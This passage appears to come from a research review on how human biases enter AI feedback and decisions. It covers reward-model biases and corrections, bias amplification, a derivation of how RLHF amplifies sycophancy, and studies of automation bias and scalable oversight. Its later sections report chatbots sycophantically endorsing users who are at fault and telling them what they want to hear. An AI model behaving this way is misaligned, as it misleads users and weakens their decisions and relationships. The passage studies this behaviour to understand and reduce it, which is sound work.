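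The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. Raters chose the answer with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when the other answer lacked one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. If nothing else differed between the answers, these rates would correspond to shifts η of 0.64 and 0.18.

In the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The models therefore tended to favour features that people mildly disliked. Imbalances in the training data may have caused this, but the evidence is only correlational. The training data had only a small imbalance for jargon, yet jargon was one of the two features on which the reward models' choices differed most from people's.

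To correct the bias, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the original preferred answer as the winner. They then trained the reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, mixing in some ordinary examples for two of the features, to teach it that the feature doesn't make an answer better. On average, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people preferred the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

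The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | How often models preferred it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than expected by chance. The vagueness result is weakened because the researchers acted as the human judges and knew what they were testing.

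Disagreement may have risen for structure and sycophancy because the added examples always penalise these features. The reward models had favoured structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy slightly less, so the training overcorrected. Developers need to measure people's own preferences first to know whether a feature needs correcting.

The human standard was also unreliable for some features. The study scored agreement among its three judges as 1 when they were unanimous and 2/3 when they split two to one, leaving out ties and three-way splits. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Judges who picked between the two answers at random, without using the "tie" option, would score 75%. No reward model could match such votes closely. Where people do agree, the method brings the model closer to their preferences, whether or not those preferences are biased. If people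 prefer lists only because lists look thorough, a perfectly corrected model will still favor lists.

### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three interventions meant to make people's answers fit the model, instead of fitting the model to people. They used the delivery game from the research on regret and taught every subject the same rewards, so that any change in the answers would come from how people expressed their preferences, not from what they wanted.

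**Showing partial return or regret.** Some subjects saw each clip's partial return and others saw its regret, but neither group was told to use the number. In both groups, which had 39 and 43 people, answers fitted the model based on that number significantly better than a control group's answers did. Developers couldn't do this in practice, because calculating either number requires the rewards the system is trying to learn.

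**Training.** Subjects learned to calculate either partial return or regret and practised with feedback. With 10 people per group, training significantly improved the fit to both models. When subjects then moved to a different game, the effect lasted for partial return but not for regret. Those who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, which suggests that the task had tired them. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained subjects already followed the regret model fairly closely.

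A better fit didn't always produce a better reward function. In the original game, training people to use partial return made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to that model's problems with identifiability, meaning that people can follow the model faithfully and still give answers that don't determine what they want.

**Wording.** The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect on the fit to regret. These groups had only nine people each. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping they would consider how well each clip turned out. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret,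 which ignores luck.

Rewording the question is the easiest of these changes, but its effects were small and hard to predict. Training raters had a larger effect, but it takes time and works only if raters can apply the rule without exhausting themselves. Both methods are riskier for chatbot ratings than for a game with fixed rewards. If raters form a preference only when asked, a new question may produce a different preference instead of a clearer report of an existing one. Raters may also change their answers depending on what they think the answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed they were training an AI system.

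Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some questions. Repetition reveals unstable answers and averages out noise, but it doesn't remove a shared bias. It is therefore a useful check on the other methods, not a replacement for them.

### What the methods need to know, and how researchers tested them

Every correction relies on some knowledge that the ratings don't supply.

| Method | What the developer must know or assume | Evidence from people |
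|---|---|---|
| Regret model | How actions lead to results, and that people recognise good decisions | 50 people with assigned rewards, in a test of which model fits, not of bias |
| KTO | The shape of people's value function, and which answers are good | Real feedback, but no measure of loss aversion |
| Adjusting β for each label | Which biases to look for, some correct answers, and a judge that can spot the biases | None, since the researchers simulated the labels |
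| Added examples | Which features to discourage, and how much people really like them | Three votes per pair, on artificial rewrites |
| Training or rewording | Which model of choice people should follow | 9 or 10 people per group, with assigned rewards |

Methods that start from a specific bias need the most knowledge, but their results are also the easiest to check. Adjusting β produced the largest gains, but in the most artificial setting. Counterexamples had a smaller effect, but comparison with human votes could show where they overcorrected.

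None of these studies took ratings from real people with a known systematic error and measured whether the correction removed it. Hosking and colleagues' experiment on confident writing would be a good starting point for such a test, because the raters missed factual errors that researchers could check. A developer could train one reward model on the raw ratings and another with a correction, then count how often each scores a confident false statement above a cautious true one.

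## Can a trained model become more biased than the people it learned from?

It can, even if the people were only slightly biased. A model trained to predict people's answers often gives whichever answer it rates most likely. If people slightly favor one kind of answer on questions they find hard, the model may give that kind of answer almost every time.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed that a trained model can become more biased than the people it learned from, in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in all. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second each, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people called 53% of them sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network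 on these 5,000 answers, and it called 65% of 300 new arrays sad.

Another 50 people then worked with the network. On their own, they called 49.9% of arrays sad. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time, and 61% in the last of six blocks. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that array, so they had learned the bias rather than just anchoring on a single piece of advice.

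In a human-only version, people took the network's place. They saw 100 arrays with earlier participants' answers, then judged ten new arrays. They called 54.8% of the new arrays sad, which wasn't significantly more than the people they had learned from did. When another group worked with these people's answers, that group's own judgements hardly changed, from 50.6% sad to 51.5%.

The network's answers were more biased than people's, but its label mattered too. When their partner disagreed with them, participants changed their answer this often:

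| Real partner | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 33% | 17% |
| People | 32% | 11% |

In both of the mislabelled groups, participants still became more biased, calling about 55% of arrays sad in the last block.

Glickman and Sharot describe the process as a feedback loop, but they ran only one cycle of it. They didn't retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, or test how long the learned bias lasted.

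### Why the majority answer takes over

To find out why the network exaggerated people's bias, Glickman and Sharot trained it on four sets of labels.

| Training labels | Correct labels | "Sad" in the labels | "Sad" in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to add a bias | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| People's answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random, with the same 3% bias | 50% | 53% | 100% |

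When the training labels were accurate apart from a 3% bias toward "sad", the network's answers also had a 3% bias. When the labels were random apart from that bias, the network answered "sad" every time. Random labels are unrelated to the faces, so the network matches the most labels, 53%, by always answering "sad". Answering "sad" at random 53% of the time would match only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%.

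People's answers fall between these extremes, and for the same shift in those answers, more noise produces a more biased model. Suppose, as in the earlier formula for noise and shift, that the log-odds of a person saying "sad" are η + βΔ, where Δ is how sad the array is, with zero as the midpoint. A model that always gives the more likely answer says "sad" whenever Δ is above −η/β. With η = 0.12, people call a balanced array sad 53% of the time, whatever β is. The model's cut-off moves only to −0.01 if β is 12, but it moves to −1 if β is 0.12, where people's answers are noisier.

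The network may also have exaggerated the bias because it learned the task poorly from people's answers. It judged only 66% of new arrays correctly, compared with 96% after training on correct labels, so it may have defaulted to "sad" for arrays it couldn't tell apart.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a social version of the problem, in which a model labels photographs of female health workers. Two thirds of the women are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. The most accurate model labels every woman a nurse and is right 67% of the time. A model that randomly assigns the label "nurse" two thirds of the time preserves the original proportions but is right only 56% of the time. The paper also cites a real dataset in which 67% of the cooking pictures had the label "female". A network trained on it applied that label to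 84% of them.

### The same step in RLHF

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains that RLHF changes the probabilities from which chatbots sample. So although chatbots usually sample their answers, this doesn't necessarily protect them from the problem. Suppose a user is wrong about something and the model has two possible answers, one that agrees and one that corrects the mistake.

1. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is therefore higher by g = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.
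2. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight τ, for departing from the original model. If the original model agrees with probability p and the new one with probability q, the quantity to maximise is

q·g − τ·[ q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ]

3. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + g/τ

Training therefore adds g/τ to the log-odds of agreeing. If the original model agrees half the time and τ is 0.1, the log-odds rise from 0 to 4.05, and the new model agrees about 98% of the time.

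With a penalty of τ = 1, the new model would agree 60% of the time, exactly as often as raters preferred agreement. A smaller penalty makes the model more one-sided than the raters, and as τ approaches zero, it always gives the answer the majority prefers.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, that reinforcement learning finds the best possible policy, and that rewards don't vary among agreeing answers or among correcting answers. The scale of the rewards also matters, because dividing them all by ten has the same effect as raising τ from 0.1 to 1. The 98% therefore illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict how any real chatbot would behave.

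The effect also depends on how often the original model agreed. The same training would raise a 1% agreement rate to 37%, but it couldn't make a model that never agreed start agreeing. When answers of the same kind earn different rewards, the highest-scoring ones have the most influence, so a few very highly rated flattering answers can make the model agree more often even if agreeing answers score worse on average.

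The researchers also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher on average and less common on the others. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

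The smallest correction that stops agreement from rising subtracts a fixed amount (0.405 in the two-answer example) from the reward of agreeing answers. To apply it, a developer has to detect both when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. The researchers derived this correction mathematically but didn't train a model with it.

### Amplified biases in moral advice

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the moral choices and advice of language models with people's decisions. Its first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When following a moral rule conflicted with achieving the best outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing) than people did. The models were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted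 with the common good.

A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse depending on how a question was worded. For example, a model with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should I report my employer?" and to "Should I keep quiet about my employer?" People didn't show this bias. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in the models' answers to everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

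The bias towards "no" is more clearly an error, because it makes the models' advice contradictory. Favouring inaction (omission bias) may instead reflect the view that causing harm is worse than allowing it, which some people hold after careful thought. But of the two, only omission bias can be an amplified human bias, because the people in these studies had no bias towards "no".

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Cheung and colleagues' last study compared three versions of the language model Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version with only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, did not, nor did a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot fine-tuning caused the biases, but it doesn't show that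 human ratings were responsible, because developers also fine-tune chatbots on example answers.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found instead that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. They tested 32 cognitive biases, including framing and anchoring. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two sets of example instructions and answers, training each combination three times. On a measure of how clearly the models form groups, from 0 (no clear groups) to 1 (perfect), grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. Both scores are low, so much of the variation followed neither pretraining nor fine-tuning data.

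The two studies may be compatible, with pretraining determining which biases a model is prone to and fine-tuning determining how strongly they appear. In Itzhak and colleagues' experiments, some biases were almost absent after pretraining and strong after fine-tuning. For instance, one model's tendency to let its prior beliefs sway its judgement of invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. Itzhak and colleagues also fine-tuned on example answers instead of human comparisons, so their experiment doesn't test RLHF. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

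### Stereotypes and hiring

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social bias. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the images, although men of all ethnicities make up 44% of financial managers in the United States. Participants were shown six faces that differed in race and gender and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% of the time afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead chose him 28% of the time before and 27% afterward.

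Advice can also push against a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 people. Participants chose character traits that suited strangers' faces, first alone and then with recommendations that the researchers said came from an AI. When the recommendations followed gender stereotypes, people's choices became more stereotyped. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes eliminated people's bias and effectively reversed it, but had less influence than the stereotyped ones. They were more persuasive when the language model GPT-3.5 turned the recommended traits into a description of the person. All the faces were of young white adults, and the task was to form first impressions, not make hiring decisions.

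Experiments on hiring suggest that people resist a model's bias only when it is obvious. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes research by Wilson and colleagues in which participants worked with a system that favoured candidates of one race. Participants' choices matched the system's preferences almost exactly when its bias was moderate, whichever group it favoured, and participants resisted only when the bias was extreme.

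Fine-tuning can make a bias harder to notice. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite research by Hofmann and colleagues on models that described African Americans positively when asked directly. Several models were more likely to assign a speaker a lower-status job when the same content was in African American English instead of standard American English. An employer who checked such a model only by asking about its attitudes would miss this bias.

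### Quick choices as training data

The bias in a model's training data also depends on how carefully people make their choices. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation had a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. People who had 15 minutes to decide were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested their own group. For people who had 5 minutes and a fast-moving countdown, the difference was 3.1 points.

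The researchers then used these choices to train two algorithms that rank films. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others on average, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

Ranking can magnify a small bias, much as always giving the majority answer does. Suppose people choose 19% of the films that their own group recommends and 18% of the rest. If the films are otherwise equally appealing, an algorithm that sorts them by predicted chance of being chosen will put every film the person's own group recommends above all the others.

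A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives weaker support to the idea that haste is to blame. The men favoured their own group by 0.8 points when they had plenty of time and 0.5 points when rushed, and neither figure was statistically significant. Yet the algorithm trained on the unhurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 1.9 places higher, and the one trained on the rushed choices ranked them 3.3 places higher. This shows that an algorithm can have a clear bias even when the choices it learned from don't. But the rushed choices were no more biased on average, so it isn't clear that haste caused the difference between the algorithms.

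Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern on Facebook by asking 662 American users how much they wanted to see each post in their News Feed. Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. The researchers found no detectable bias in People You May Know, the feature that suggests new friends. Users reported thinking more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The results were similar for Hindu and Muslim users in India. The difference in bias between the two Facebook systems fits the theory that automatic choices produce more biased algorithms, but the systems also differ in many other ways.

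### When a bias doesn't grow

A bias could grow with each generation of models if people publish a model's outputs and developers train the next model on them. Taori and Hashimoto show that this growth has a limit as long as people keep adding data of their own. In the long run, suppose a share h of the data comes from people, and each model is more biased than its training data by at most δ. If the model's bias exceeds people's by e, the bias in the data exceeds people's by (1 − h)·e. The model can add up to δ to this, so at the limit

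e = (1 − h)·e + δ, which gives e = δ/h

If people supply half of the data, the excess bias can't rise above 2δ. If they supply a fifth, the limit is 5δ.

The protection this gives depends on δ. In one test, half of the images in a dataset showed dogs, and models supplied 80% of the new labels in each round. The share of images that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. Another test used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the labels were "female". The first model already labelled 90% of the pictures "female", so δ was about 20 points and the limit of 5δ was too high to constrain the bias. After 16 rounds, the share had risen to 97%.

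Sampling also helped keep language models stable. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained a small model on data that included its own text and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average number per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its text, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely text instead.

Working with an accurate system can improve people's own judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and gave each answer before seeing an algorithm's. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by 2 points. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms influenced people equally,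 but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

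## How do users' biases change the decisions they make with AI advice?

Even accurate advice can lead to a bad decision, because the person who receives it still has to combine it with their own judgement. Four biases affect how people do this:

- **Anchoring** pulls a judgement towards the first figure or opinion a person encounters. An AI's estimate can act as an anchor even when the person has good reason to doubt it.
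- **Automation bias** leads people to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. They may accept a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.
- **Confirmation bias** leads people to favour information that fits what they already believe. They may accept an AI's answer too readily when it agrees with them and dismiss it too readily when it doesn't.
- **Base-rate neglect** leads people to give too little weight to how common something is, like the subjects who ignored how many engineers and lawyers were in a group.

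### How a sound recommendation can lead to a worse decision

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates base-rate neglect with breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer. The scan detects 80% of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, along with 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 107 positive results, or about 7%, therefore come from women with cancer.

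Suppose an AI system reads the scans and recommends a follow-up test for all 107 women. Treating a cancer early has a value of 10, treating a healthy woman has a value of −1, and the follow-up test has a value of −0.5 and is always right.

| Decision | Total value |
|---|---|
| Test all 107 women again and treat the 8 with cancer | 80 − 53.5 = 26.5 |
| Ignore the AI and treat nobody | 0 |
| Treat all 107 women at once | 80 − 99 = −19 |

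The recommendation is sound, but a doctor who mistakes the 80% detection rate for the chance that a flagged woman has cancer will value immediate treatment at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 per patient, and testing first at 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 7.5. The doctor therefore skips the test, which leaves the patients worse off than if the AI had never flagged them. According to von Felten and colleagues, physicians do make this mistake.

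### Pathologists with and without time pressure

Researchers often measure reliance on advice by treating the final judgement as a weighted average:

final judgement = (1 − w)·(own estimate) + w·(advice)

A high w isn't necessarily a bias. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is

w = s²/(s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the person's errors and a that of the AI's. Advice as accurate as the person's own estimate deserves a weight of 0.5, and advice with errors half as large deserves 0.8.

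In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task from the experts' own work. The experts made their estimates first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

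That small change in weight can change an expert's decision. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Suppose the true figure is 28%, the expert's own estimate is 29% and the AI's is 20%. With a weight of 0.41 on the AI, the expert settles on 25.3% and correctly accepts the sample. With a weight of 0.48, the expert settles on 24.7% and rejects it. The AI's estimate was off by only 8 percentage points, less than the experts' average error when working alone.

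Rosbach and colleagues found that in 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7%, an expert moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also lay. In another 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one, in line with the AI. So although the AI reduced the average error, experts who switched sides to agree with it were wrong more often than right. The risk of being misled when the AI is wrong is also higher than 7%, because the 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right.

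Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, with 19 in each condition. Their average error rose from 19 to 28 points, but with so few cases the increase could be due to chance.

The main weakness of the experiment is that no group repeated the task without the AI. An expert who says 27% one week might say 24% two weeks later without any advice. If the AI's estimate was also below 25%, the study would count this as automation bias. The weights have a similar problem because a second look at an image gives the expert new information about the truth. That information would correlate with the AI's estimate, which is also related to the truth, even if the expert ignored the AI. Time pressure makes the first estimate less reliable, which could by itself raise the AI's weight. The experiment shows that experts can end up agreeing with a wrong AI, but its figures probably overstate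 how often the AI was the cause.

### When the model also gets the base rates wrong

An AI system can make a similar base-rate mistake if its training data overrepresent one class. Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when people use such a system. They recruited 46 people online in the UK, most with little medical knowledge, to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as extremely common and dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants diagnosed each patient from ten symptoms that don't clearly distinguish the three diseases, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their own.

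Each participant judged 60 cases with a balanced model, trained on equal numbers of each disease, and 60 with an unbalanced model, whose training data were about 90% dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right half of the time. The unbalanced model's advice doubled the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced model's. By the study's estimates, people chose dengue about half as often as a cold with the balanced model and slightly more often than a cold with the unbalanced one.

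People also rejected much of the unbalanced model's correct advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 55% of the time with the balanced model and 12% with the unbalanced one. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the unbalanced model's bias and stopped relying on that model altogether.

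Another explanation is that people were using the base rates they had read. The cases didn't follow those rates, since the balanced set had an even mix of diseases and the unbalanced set had extra dengue. Someone who remembered that dengue is very rare would have rejected most diagnoses of it, and the study would have counted this as a failure to use correct advice.

The study may also understate how much people neglected base rates before they saw any advice. Von Felten and colleagues concluded that there was little neglect for dengue, on the grounds that people chose it less often than a cold. But their estimates imply that people chose dengue in about a quarter of cases, which is far too often for a disease with only a handful of locally acquired infections in Europe. The experiment gives stronger evidence for the claim that a skewed model can worsen this neglect than for the claim that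 people start without it.

### Agreement and confidence

People respond differently when an AI agrees with them than when it disagrees. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 volunteers, mostly from the researchers' personal networks, to diagnose invented patients from short descriptions. In each trial, participants chose one of three diagnoses and then heard a scripted AI recommendation that confirmed or contradicted their choice. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed but barely changed when it disagreed.

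The difference in how often people changed their minds isn't evidence of bias, because even a perfectly rational person has no reason to change a diagnosis that the AI has confirmed. The confidence ratings more strongly suggest bias, because someone who learns from agreement should usually learn from disagreement too. However, the average rating combines people who kept their diagnosis with people who switched to the AI's. The researchers didn't score the diagnoses for correctness, so the experiment can't show whether the advice made decisions worse.

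Agreement between a person and an AI does the most harm when both make the same mistake. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pathologists held on to a wrong estimate more firmly when an AI's estimate matched it. Time pressure weakened this effect, but it seemed to strengthen anchoring in the later study.

### Checking an AI's work

These biases matter especially for people whose job is to catch an AI's mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied scalable oversight, or ways for people to check AI systems that know more than they do. They ran two experiments with two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

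In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, then discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the AI's direct answer every time.

Participants had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones. On average, the discussion multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's answer by 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. People who overruled a wrong answer had often caught the chatbot contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may fail with more capable models, whose mistakes may be more consistent.

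Half of the participants first read arguments that the AI had written for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help when the AI was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the finding needs further testing.

People had much more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes after seeing the AI's answer. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Neither group did better than the AI alone.

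After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Confirmation bias could explain this if they looked for evidence that supported the answer they had just read. But the questions were hard, and non-experts might find misleading evidence even without seeing an AI's answer. Only ten people did the task without AI assistance, too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

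Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better than either did alone. Part of the advantage probably came from people already knowing some answers that the chatbot couldn't give, and that part will shrink as models become able to answer more questions.

Companies that rely on human review should compare their reviewers' accuracy with that of simply accepting the AI's answers, and also measure how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct answers they overturn. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who approves every answer is also right 95% of the time but catches no errors. A reviewer who catches half of the errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the correct answers is right 94.7% of the time. The second reviewer is slightly less accurate, but may be far more useful if the errors are dangerous.

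A reviewer's confidence, or the time they spend, is poor evidence that an answer is right. Asking reviewers for their own answer first won't necessarily solve the problem, because participants in both experiments gave an initial judgement before they saw the AI's. Specialists might do better than these participants, who mostly worked outside their own fields.

### Two findings about agreeable advice

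In the experiments described so far, the AI's answer didn't depend on what the user wanted to hear. Training on human feedback can produce sycophantic chatbots, which adjust their answers to suit the user. The findings of two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much harm this does.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since it is the average of the results from three collections of prompts (48, 51 and 47). One collection was of Reddit posts by people the community judged to have behaved badly, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

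The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which most people would consider them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour felt about 1 point more in the right, and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship, than those whose chatbot criticised it. The differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points for willingness to repair the relationship. Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't protect them from these effects.

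Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people recruited online ten tasks each from a set of 30. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Without a chatbot, the average decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. With one, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth, so on average the advice moved people away from their initial leanings. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

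| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Conflicts with other people, imagined or real | Decisions such as investing, forecasting and sharing money |
| Outcome | Feeling in the right and willingness to repair the relationship | The decision itself, usually with money at stake |
| Comparison | An AI that endorses the user's behaviour against one that criticises it | A sycophantic AI against no AI |
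| Effect of the sycophantic AI | People held more firmly to their own side | People moved towards the other side |

The two studies' different comparisons may explain much of their disagreement. Suppose a person's willingness to apologise is 4.0 without advice, 4.3 after talking to a sycophantic chatbot and 4.8 after talking to a critical one. Using their own designs, Cheng and colleagues would find that sycophancy lowers willingness by 0.5, while Conlon and Schwardmann would find that sycophantic advice raises it by 0.3. These numbers are invented, but neither study rules them out. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

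The two studies' results are more alike when their comparisons are more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to make users feel confident about their leaning, which raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%. With this version, the gap between the two groups was about the same as with no chatbot. Greater sycophancy therefore kept people closer to their initial views in both studies.

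The tasks also gave the chatbots different opportunities to help. In an investment or forecasting problem, the chatbot has the relevant facts and can mention something the user has missed. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so it didn't simply make people's choices more random. In a quarrel, the chatbot gets only one side of the story. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's view, which may be the information the user most needs.

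Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral tasks and others, but deciding how much money to give a stranger affects a person's self-image less than admitting fault to a friend. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm in personal matters like the latter.

Neither outcome directly measures good judgement. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks have no correct answer, so moving away from an initial leaning isn't always an improvement. In Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, nobody had independently judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had little to apologise for.

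The studies also differ on whether people want more sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful than the ordinary one. People may prefer agreement to criticism but still not want a chatbot that always agrees with them.

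A better test would use the same personal conflicts in four groups: no chatbot, a neutral chatbot, an agreeable one and a critical one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes close in two of its studies, which compare an AI that affirms the user's views with neutral and challenging ones. Adding a group without a chatbot would show whether agreeable advice is worse than no advice, or only worse than critical advice.

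## Can an assistant help more by modelling its user's biases?

Good advice can still lead to bad decisions, so a designer might build an assistant that predicts the user's mistakes. This requires a model of how the user makes mistakes, and if that model is wrong, the assistant's help can be harmful.

### A person with two reward functions

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives an example of such harm. He uses the dual-system theory from psychology, in which a fast, impulsive process suggests an action and a slower, deliberate process can override it at a cost. Each process has its own reward function, r₁ for the impulsive one and r₂ for the deliberate one. The person picks the action y that maximises

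r₂(y) − ψ·[r₁(y*) − r₁(y)]

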